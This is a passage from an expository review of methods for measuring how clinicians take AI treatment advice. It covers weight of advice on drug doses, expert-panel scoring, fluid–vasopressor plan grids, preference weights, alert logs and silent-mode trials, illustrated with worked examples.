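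Although physicians stopped unsafe advice far more often, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This doesn't prove that the weights were equal, but the noradrenaline doses show how they could have been similar. Physicians changed their doses by an average of 0.01 µg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Among the 19 with eye-tracking data, the final dose was still 0.04 from the AI's after safe advice and 0.30 after unsafe advice. If all the changes were towards the AI, then:

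safe advice: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

unsafe advice: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.30) = 0.21

These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different numbers of physicians. They suggest that physicians moved about a fifth of the way to the AI's noradrenaline dose whether the advice was safe or unsafe, but that the dose changed eight times as much after unsafe advice. For fluid, the average change was smaller after unsafe advice (40 ml/h) than after safe advice (80 ml/h).

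Advice can influence a physician even if she would stop it from being carried out. Suppose four physicians each plan to give 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, and an AI recommends a dangerous 0.70.

| Physician | Final dose | Weight of advice | Stops the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| D | 0.70 | 1 | No |

Physician B would stop the machine from giving the overdose, but she more than doubled the dose she prescribed after seeing the AI's recommendation. If a study used only the stop-or-allow question, she would score the same as A. Physician C ignored the advice when writing her own prescription but would let the machine give the AI's dose, so her weight of advice is the same as A's. The change in the prescription is the more relevant measure when the AI only advises, and the stop-or-allow question is more relevant when the AI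 controls a pump that a physician supervises.

Requests for help also affect the dose a patient would receive. In one scenario, unsafe advice clearly changed the noradrenaline doses physicians chose overall, but it had no apparent effect among those who did not want a second opinion. A senior colleague might have corrected the doses of those who wanted one, but the simulation ended before that could happen.

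Physicians may also reverse a decision to stop the AI. In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe recommendation then agreed to allow it.

### Extreme doses are easier to reject

The 83% stopping rate applies to errors that the researchers intended to be obvious. They based their definition of unsafe advice on *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which had identified extreme combinations of dose and patient. These included more than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and more than 240 ml/h of fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure who had already accumulated too much fluid.

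The researchers also tested the six bedside scenarios on other doctors, whose ratings matched the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Physicians in the main study were therefore judging advice that nearly all their colleagues would have recognised as safe or unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may have led them to overestimate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice, so the 17% of unsafe recommendations that physicians did not stop is probably a minimum for how often they would allow harmful advice.

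Smaller errors are harder to notice because they resemble ordinary differences between doctors. If a patient needs 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, a recommendation of 0.70 is alarming, but 0.15 could be a colleague's reasonable opinion. The physicians' own initial doses differed from their group's average by about 0.04. An AI that regularly recommended slightly too much could therefore affect many patients without anyone stopping it.

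The same problem affects the discrimination score from signal detection theory. If stopping unsafe advice counts as a hit and stopping safe advice as a false alarm, the bedside results give a score of 1.51. That score depends both on the physicians' skill and on how far apart the researchers set the safe and unsafe doses. A more informative experiment would test errors of several sizes, such as 1.5, 2 and 4 times a reasonable dose, and report the stopping rate for each. It would need many more trials, because each physician in the bedside study saw only two unsafe recommendations.

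Testing smaller errors would also make it harder to decide which doses count as unsafe. Even the extreme definitions include decisions that some doctors might defend, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Doctors had done this in 54% of the entries where blood pressure was low in the hospital records that Festor and colleagues analysed for the 2022 study. The researchers suggest that some doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise relatively well.

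### Comparing doses with an expert panel

Researchers can instead have experts choose a dose for each patient and measure how close clinicians come to it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight clinicians and 40 cases. A panel of three diabetes specialists agreed on a reference dose of insulin for each case. The clinicians chose doses in three rounds, at least a week apart: first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation.

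The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. Only the drop from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant. Adding the explanation to the AI's dose made no significant difference, so the results don't establish He and colleagues' suggestion that explanations may be indispensable in some settings. The rounds also followed a fixed order, so clinicians may have improved partly because they were seeing the same cases for the third time.

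The total improvement of 0.25 units is smaller than the one-unit step on most insulin pens. It could still matter if it came from correcting a few large errors, which an average can't show. The researchers therefore also counted how often clinicians agreed with the panel. A dose counted as agreement if it was within 20% of the panel's dose and changed the patient's insulin in the same direction. Clinicians agreed with the panel 82% of the time when shown the AI's dose and 85% when also shown the explanation.

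Suppose a patient takes 10 units and the panel raises the dose to 12. A clinician who chooses 11 or 14 counts as agreeing with the panel, because both doses are increases and within 20% of 12. A clinician who stays at 10 is also within 20% but counts as disagreeing, because she has not raised the dose. This rule distinguishes a small increase from no increase, which the size of the error alone would not do.

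The 20% limit is much stricter for small doses. If the panel chooses 20 units, any dose from 16 to 24 is close enough. If it chooses 4, the limit is 0.8 units either way, so a clinician who prescribes whole units must match the panel exactly. Average error has the opposite weakness, because a one-unit error counts the same whether the correct dose is 4 or 20. Researchers could allow for both weaknesses by accepting any dose within 20% or one unit, whichever is larger.

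Both scores measure closeness to the experts' dose, not the AI's. If the panel chooses 10 units and the AI recommends 14, a clinician who moves from 6 to 10 eliminates her error by moving only halfway to the AI's dose. If she accepts the full 14, her error is 4 units, the same as before she saw the advice. He and colleagues recorded doses before and after clinicians saw the AI's recommendation, so they could also have calculated the weight of advice and tested whether clinicians moved further towards the AI when its dose was closer to the panel's.

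## Measuring advice-taking when clinicians choose among treatments

Choosing between drugs or treatment plans is harder to score than choosing a dose, because the options don't fall on a numerical scale and there is often no single correct answer. Researchers have used experts' opinions in place of a correct answer, measured how close a doctor's plan is to the AI's, or asked doctors how much weight they give to each benefit and side effect.

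### Experts in place of a correct answer

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran an early experiment of the first kind, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). In August 2019 they asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had already rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or a best choice (1). Each drug's score was its most common rating for that patient, and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose.

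Every clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with simulated AI advice, which recommended a top-rated drug in eight cases and a bottom-rated one in four. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Only the drop with bad advice was statistically significant (p = 0.0018). Across all 12 advised cases they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without advice, although following the AI every time would have given 0.667.

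These scores allow a rough estimate of how many decisions the advice changed. If it worked only by persuading some clinicians to adopt the recommended drug, and those clinicians would otherwise have scored the unaided average, then good advice changed about 4% of decisions (0.027 ÷ 0.643) and bad advice changed about 16% (0.058 ÷ 0.357). The scores can't confirm these figures, because switching from a poor drug to any top-rated one raises a clinician's score as much as switching to the one the AI recommended.

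Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning directly agreed with the AI, choosing the same drug, 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the AI about 4% of the time, so the 5% may come from well-informed clinicians who distrusted the AI or from participants who answered carelessly. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card. Participants who claimed more familiarity also tended to score lower.

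### What the most common rating hides

Giving each drug its most common rating makes scoring simple, but it hides disagreement among the experts. The ratings below are invented.

| Drug | Five experts' ratings | Most common rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | Tie | 0.5 |

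Drugs A and B get the same score, although two of the five experts consider B a worst choice. A doctor who refuses an AI's recommendation of B would lose a full point for agreeing with those two experts. Averaging the experts' ratings gives A and B different scores, but it gives the same score to C, which every expert considers fair, and D, on which they disagree. If researchers publish all the ratings, readers can check whether the results depend on drugs the experts disagree about.

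Averaging the scores over many decisions loses more information. Clinicians would average 0.357 whether they chose a best drug in 36% of cases and a worst drug in the rest, or a fair drug in 71% and a worst drug in the rest. Reporting the share of decisions at each rating would distinguish these patterns.

### Switching antibiotics from drip to tablet

Some treatment decisions have only two options. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, asked 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals whether each of 12 fictional patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The clinicians had the usual information for every case and also saw an AI's recommendation for some of them.

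Many decisions were similar with and without the AI. Where the difference was statistically significant, clinicians were less likely to switch when they had the AI (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50), which would turn a 50% chance of switching into about 12%. In the case with the clearest difference, a second tool that applied clinical guidelines also recommended staying on the drip, so the AI may not have caused the whole change.

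Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. In *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, argues that this challenges concerns about over-reliance. But clinicians who ignored all the advice would also have made similar decisions with and without it, so the result doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

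Whether the advice is to change a treatment or keep it may matter as much as the quality of the advice. In interviews, participants described a culture of caution, which may favor keeping the current treatment. An overall acceptance rate would combine responses to both kinds of advice, so researchers should report a separate rate for each.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record timing, so a clinician who would switch the patient to tablets tomorrow gives the same answer as one who would continue the drip for another week.

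### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Doctors often accept part of a treatment plan. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 intensive care clinicians over video as they thought aloud while making decisions about four real sepsis patients. The clinicians decided about the first patient without AI advice, then saw recommendations from the AI Clinician for the other three. For both fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

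The researchers found four patterns:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated with it, accepting some parts and changing or rejecting others.
- Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole.
- Two trusted it enough to accept at least part of every recommendation.

An accept-or-reject score would describe the first and third groups well, but it would misrepresent the twelve clinicians who negotiated. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, they agreed with the AI about fluids or vasopressors but not both. Others accepted a treatment but changed its amount or timing. One did not strongly object to the small dose of noradrenaline the AI recommended, but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours for a response. Some clinicians also found the AI's fluid doses unrealistic, and one compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling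 water on her".

Clinicians' choices matched the AI's on both treatments about 42% of the time with advice and 33% without it. Since no correct answer was available, the researchers also compared choices with what the patient's original doctor had done and with what most senior doctors in the study chose without AI. Clinicians agreed with the senior doctors' majority 50% of the time with advice and 63% without it. Yet only six of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the majority fully matched the AI's. The advice may have led clinicians to change their usual plans without adopting the AI's.

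That evidence is weak. The differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favours the unaided decisions because the researchers used the senior doctors' unaided choices both to determine the majority and to calculate how often unaided clinicians agreed with it.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, found that an AI can also influence a decision without recommending anything. They showed 25 physicians various kinds of AI information about sepsis patients. Every AI display for one patient mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, but not all the displays recommended them. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display for this patient, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of those did so. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

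Another display showed that a patient had a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for further evidence, decided the problem had resolved and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. The AI's information seems to have led physicians to act against what it implied, although the numbers are very small. A measure that counts only movement towards the advice would miss this influence.

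### A grid of fluids and vasopressors

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured partial adoption on a larger scale. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six cases each, chosen for their complexity. Physicians picked a plan for the next four hours from a grid that combined four fluid options (diuretics, no fluid, up to a litre of fluid, or more than a litre) with three vasopressor options (none, one, or several). Each case also had two to four conditional plans, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

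The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see one recommended plan, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice, and these 225 decisions served as the comparison.

Five intensive care doctors, each with at least 15 years of experience, rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's advice. A plan's score was usually the median of their ratings. For 28 of the 88 plans, the ratings differed by more than three points, so the panel discussed the plan and agreed on a score. The researchers called a choice "optimal" if no other plan for that patient had a higher score. Each case had between one and four optimal plans, but in some cases the highest score was only 5 (somewhat likely to help).

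| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended plan did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). No form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice, although the difference for the recommended plan was close to significant (p = 0.077).

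The researchers emphasise that physicians who were given a recommended plan did far better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. But they would have reached about 47% by ignoring it completely. Only the gain of nine percentage points above that 47% would show that flawed advice helped, and that gain may be due to chance. The evidence for it was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67).

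To measure partial adoption, the researchers sorted the plans clinicians chose into three categories. A plan was "mentioned" if the AI had named it. It was "adjacent" if it matched a mentioned plan on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. All remaining plans were "other".

When the AI recommended one plan, physicians chose it 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice. By the persuasion-rate formula, the advice turned a net (0.268 − 0.080) ÷ (1 − 0.080) = 20% of disagreements into agreement. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance.

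The share of adjacent choices hardly changed overall (33.3% without advice and 33.2% with it). But it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers conclude that physicians selectively adapted poor advice into better plans. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

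Physicians' starting positions could produce the same pattern even if physicians were no more likely to follow good advice than poor advice. Suppose 40% of physicians move one step towards the AI's plan, whether the advice is good or poor, and the rest don't move.

| Advice | One step away before | Two steps away before | One step away after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 − 20 + 8 = 38 |
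| Poor | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 25 − 10 + 20 = 35 |

The share of physicians choosing a plan adjacent to the AI's falls with good advice and rises with poor advice, even though physicians respond to both in the same way. This happens because more physicians start with an adjacent plan when the advice is good, and some of them switch to the AI's plan. In the experiment, unaided physicians were also about twice as likely to choose an adjacent plan in cases with good advice.

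The comparison between good and poor advice is based on only six patients, and judging from the percentages, the single recommendation was good for about two of them. Adjacent plans did well under poor advice partly because, for these patients, the panel's preferred plans were often close to the AI's. With other patients, the best plan might be far from the AI's on the grid. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

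### Five doctors on one grid

An invented case shows how scoring advice only as followed or not followed can mislead. The numbers in the grid are a panel's ratings. The AI recommends more than a litre of fluid with one vasopressor, a mediocre plan, which the panel rated 4.

| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| One vasopressor | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 (AI's plan) |
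| Several vasopressors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Five doctors each make a plan, see the advice and decide again.

| Doctor | Initial plan (rating) | Final plan (rating) | Steps from the AI's plan | Followed the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No fluid, no vasopressor (2) | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor (7) | 3, then 1 | No |
| B | Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor (7) | Same (7) | 1, then 1 | No |
| C | No fluid, no vasopressor (2) | AI's plan (4) | 3, then 0 | Yes |
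| D | No fluid, no vasopressor (2) | Same (2) | 3, then 3 | No |
| E | Up to 1 litre, no vasopressor (4) | More than 1 litre, no vasopressor (3) | 2, then 1 | No |

Only Doctor C counts as taking advice under a followed-or-not score. Doctor A, who started both treatments after seeing the AI's plan, gets the same score as Doctor D, who changed nothing. Doctor A also ended with a much better plan than Doctor C.

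A measure that counts every change of plan would count Doctor A as having responded. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a measure of this kind. But such a measure would give Doctors A, C and E the same score, even though A adopted the best plan and E changed to a worse one.

The final plans of A, B and E all count as adjacent, even though B was never influenced. The 2026 experiment did not collect initial plans, so it could not show which physicians had changed their plans.

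Counting steps also treats every step as equal, though starting a first vasopressor may be a bigger decision than giving a little more fluid. Two hospitals that draw the grid with different cut-offs could also get different distances. As with doses, researchers can report fluids and vasopressors separately.

Conditional plans are even harder to classify as following or not following the AI's advice. The AI in the experiment could not recommend them, so a physician who chose one could never count as having fully followed its advice. For one patient, the share of physicians who made the vasopressor conditional on the response to fluid was 24 percentage points higher when the AI recommended a plan than when it gave no advice. That looks like the negotiation over timing in the 2023 interviews.

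### Letting doctors set the weights

In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that separates the AI's predictions from the doctor's priorities. In this pilot study, 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians chose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients. For each drug, the tool gave simulated probabilities of remission, weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue.

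Each physician used three versions of the tool, one per patient. The first showed only the probabilities. The second ranked the drugs with weights that three senior psychiatrists had chosen, and the third let physicians set the weights with sliders. Both rankings used a weighted average:

score of a drug = sum of (weight × normalised value of each outcome) ÷ sum of weights

One of the patients, Emma, is particularly worried about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. The tool gives her a 46% chance of remission and a 25% chance of sexual dysfunction on sertraline, compared with 39% and 5% on bupropion. Consider only these two drugs and outcomes, and let remission count twice as much as avoiding sexual dysfunction:

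sertraline: (2 × 46 + 1 × 75) ÷ 3 = 55.7

bupropion: (2 × 39 + 1 × 95) ÷ 3 = 57.7

Bupropion ranks first. If remission counted four times as much, sertraline would lead by 51.8 to 50.2. Two doctors can therefore accept the same predictions and choose different drugs because they weight the outcomes differently.

Physicians changed their initial choice in 33.3% of cases (about six of 18) when they set the weights, 26.3% (about five of 19) when they saw only probabilities, and 15.8% (about three of 19) when experts set the weights. These totals leave out decisions where the initial choice was missing. A gap of three decisions is weak evidence that control over the weights makes physicians more willing to change their choice. The measure also counted a switch to any drug as a change, even if the tool ranked that drug low.

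Physicians said they had changed their choice in 59.1%, 54.5% and 36.4% of cases, or half of the time overall, but their recorded choices changed in only a quarter of the decisions that had an initial answer. Counting every decision with a missing initial answer as a change would raise the figure to only 36%. Some physicians may have counted becoming more confident in a drug, or settling on one for the first time, as a change.

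The physicians rated the version with sliders most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for probabilities alone and 3.41 for expert weights. These ratings don't measure whether the weights match a doctor's real priorities. A doctor could move the sliders until the drug she already preferred came first, and the tool would then appear to support her choice. Researchers could prevent this by asking for the weights before showing the predictions.

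The meaning of a weight also depends on how the tool scales the outcomes. The calculation above used percentages directly. Suppose the tool instead gives the best of the five drugs a 1 on each outcome and the worst a 0. Sertraline has the highest chance of remission and bupropion the lowest, so they get 1 and 0. On avoiding sexual dysfunction, sertraline gets 0 and bupropion 0.91. With the same two-to-one weights, sertraline now scores higher than bupropion, 0.67 to 0.30. The new scale stretches a seven-point difference in remission to the full range, so "twice as important" no longer means the same thing.

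Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted average can't represent every preference. A patient may accept a small risk of weight gain but refuse any drug with more than a 20% chance of it, or may find fatigue much worse if she also gains weight. Her doctor could reject the top-ranked drug for either reason, and no slider setting would fully explain the decision.

### Comparing panels, grids and weights

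Each method records a different part of a treatment decision.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel rating | How good experts consider the chosen plan | Whether the advice caused the choice, and priorities that the experts did not know about |
| Distance on a grid | How far a plan moved towards or away from the advice | Whether the move helped the patient, and how much each step matters |
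| Explicit weights | How a doctor trades benefits against side effects | Whether she believes the predictions, and preferences that a weighted average can't express |

The same choice can look wrong when judged by an expert panel's ratings and right when judged by the doctor's own weights. If experts rate sertraline highest for a typical patient with Emma's symptoms, a doctor who chooses bupropion loses marks, even if she chose it because Emma is worried about sexual dysfunction. Her weights would explain the choice. But a poor decision can also fit a doctor's weights. A doctor who gave remission no weight could choose the drug least likely to work and still be consistent, though a panel would probably object.

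Researchers can combine the methods by asking clinicians for a plan and weights before they see the advice, and for a plan again afterwards. The panel can then rate both plans, knowing the patient's stated preferences but not the AI's recommendation. Distance is harder to include when the options are different drugs. Fluid volumes have a natural order, but researchers can only say whether bupropion is closer to sertraline or to mirtazapine after deciding which properties of the drugs matter.

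### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

In practice, doctors also see what happens to their patients after treatment. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use such outcomes to correct an AI. They recruited physicians online and asked each to treat 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

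The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The researchers knew how well the drug worked because they set these probabilities.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
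| Gave the drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating, according to the researchers | 50 | 0 |

Physicians knew nothing about the patients except the labels, so the differences in treatment directly show the labels' influence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other group. Treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so this difference meant about five fewer recoveries per physician. No group worked without labels, so the results can't show whether the "high" label encouraged treatment, the "low" label discouraged it, or both.

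The physicians' own decisions limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, a physician who treated all 30 "high sensitivity" patients would see about 21 recover, but would not learn that about 21 would have recovered without the drug. Physicians had better evidence in the other group, where the average physician left 19 patients untreated and about 13 of them recovered. Physicians still rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100 for that group.

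Some physicians may have understood the question differently from the researchers, who defined effectiveness as the difference between recovery rates with and without the drug. In both experiments, the average rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who gave that percentage as her rating would look badly mistaken about the useless drug even if she had counted recoveries correctly. But this reading of the question can't explain the lower ratings for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

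Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the disease was unfamiliar and the instructions gave no information on whether anyone had tested the AI. But a physician whose initial trust was reasonable should rely on the labels less as contrary evidence builds up. The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, including the first few, when physicians had almost no evidence. Comparing the gap between the two groups for the first ten patients and the last ten would show whether physicians were learning slowly or not at all.

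## Measuring advice-taking in routine care

In an experiment, researchers decide what advice each clinician sees and ask for an answer every time. In a working hospital or clinic, they usually have to work out whether clinicians followed the advice by using the patient-record software's logs of what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next.

### What the software records

A log can record whether advice appeared, whether a clinician opened it, whether she clicked to accept or override it, and which orders she placed afterwards. What these records mean depends on how the advice is displayed. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), the most common alerts are pop-ups that block the screen until the clinician acknowledges them. Nearly every pop-up will therefore count as seen, though she may not have read it. A risk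 score on a dashboard may count as "shown" even if nobody looks at it.

Researchers usually summarise the log with two rates:

acceptance rate = advice accepted ÷ advice shown (or opened)

override rate = advice overridden ÷ advice shown (or opened)

The two need not add up to 100%, because clinicians postpone some advice and never answer some of it.

Suppose an AI raises 1,000 alerts, each recommending a blood test. Clinicians open 400 of them and order the test after 100 of those. The acceptance rate is 10% of the alerts shown or 25% of those opened. The 10% figure describes how the whole system performs, including alerts that nobody notices, while the 25% figure describes how clinicians respond to advice they have opened. If the 1,000 alerts concerned 500 patients, and each of the 100 tests was for a different patient, the rate per patient is 20%.

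None of these figures shows how many tests clinicians would have ordered anyway. This is a particular problem when an AI learns from clinicians' own actions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes a widely used sepsis model that reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 53% when the model was restricted to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A clinician who prescribes antibiotics after such an alert may already have suspected sepsis.

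### What counts as accepting or overriding

Studies also differ in what they count as acceptance. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, a machine-learning system that raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations, either by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding a diagnosis may leave the patient's treatment unchanged. The study compares this acceptance rate with 43% for another system, MedAware, but MedAware's accepted alerts led to changed prescriptions.

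Clinicians who override an alert may still follow its advice later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In another 11, they said they planned to order a different dose, which may be partial adoption. Some clinicians may have picked whichever reason closed the alert fastest, so researchers should check whether they did what they said they would.

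### A sepsis warning system at five hospitals

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) was an early large field study of a machine-learning system that warned of sepsis at five US hospitals between 2018 and 2020. The warning appeared as an icon in the patient list. Clinicians could open it and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

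The system flagged 31,591 hospital visits, and clinicians recorded an evaluation for 28,243 of them (89%). They confirmed sepsis in 10,644, which is 38% of the evaluated alerts and 34% of all alerts. Henry and colleagues used the evaluation rate as their main measure of adoption. This measure counts a dismissed alert as adoption, because the system's purpose was to make a clinician consider sepsis.

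The researchers later used patient records to identify which patients had sepsis. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for these patients. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers' definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that indicate a suspected infection. Clinicians who confirm an alert are likely to place such orders, which makes their patients more likely to meet the definition.

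Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it in that time (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00, after adjustment). The alert may not have saved that time, because a clinician who had already recognised sepsis would both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study can't show how soon treatment would have started without one.

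### Why sicker patients distort the comparison

An AI that looks for danger will raise more alerts about sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Suppose its alerts have no effect on 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | With an alert | Risk of death, with or without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 | 150 | 30% |
| Less ill | 800 | 80 | 5% |

Of the 230 patients with an alert, 49 die (21%), compared with 51 of the 770 without one (7%), so the alerts appear to triple the death rate.

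The bias can favour the AI when researchers compare confirmed alerts with dismissed ones. In the five-hospital study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis if the patient lacked the key symptoms, which made diagnosis harder, or was more severely ill overall. A later study of the same system found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) cautions that differences between the patients may still explain part of this, because nobody randomised how clinicians responded. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records.

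### Running the AI silently

Researchers can run the AI for a comparison group without showing its output. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) did this at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician fills it in, and returns a green, yellow or red response. A red response produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software stored the AI's responses without displaying them.

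Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the AI's last response about some part of the visit was red. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the visible alerts were changing little. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but was still 40% in the silent group, whose clinicians did not see them. In the silent group, 45% to 50% of visits had started in red, so some problems disappeared without anyone seeing an alert, perhaps as clinicians completed their notes. Without that group, researchers would have attributed those changes to the AI too.

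The silent group also helps separate the effect of alerts from the difficulty of the case. Clinicians in that group saw none of the AI's responses, yet visits in which it responded more often still had more treatment errors, so the alerts can't have caused those errors.

The drop to 20% reflects more than the advice, because managers also coached clinicians and showed them how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues'. Clinicians may also have cleared some red alerts by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care.

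Korom and colleagues asked independent physicians to review a random sample of visits. The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits) in the group with visible alerts. But they saw only the notes, which were longer in that group, and two reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

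Running the AI silently takes none of the clinician's time. Visible alerts may lengthen visits, since the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with them and 13.0 without. But hiding alerts can put patients at risk. One young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the AI had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Researchers can agree beforehand that staff will reveal the most urgent alerts, but they then lose the comparison for the patients who may matter most.

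### Randomising whether advice appears

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a separate randomised trial at the Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult.

They randomised clinicians instead of patients to limit carry-over, because clinicians may learn from the alerts. In the earlier study, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw alerts.

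Studies that randomise clinicians need many of them, and the groups can still mix. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups, and a software error in their study briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the AI.

Hospitals can also switch the advice on at one site after another, in random order. Every site eventually gets it, but researchers must allow for other changes over time. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a study by Scott and colleagues that tested a septic-shock alert this way. With the alert visible, 39.0% of patients received early treatment, compared with 38.9% without it.

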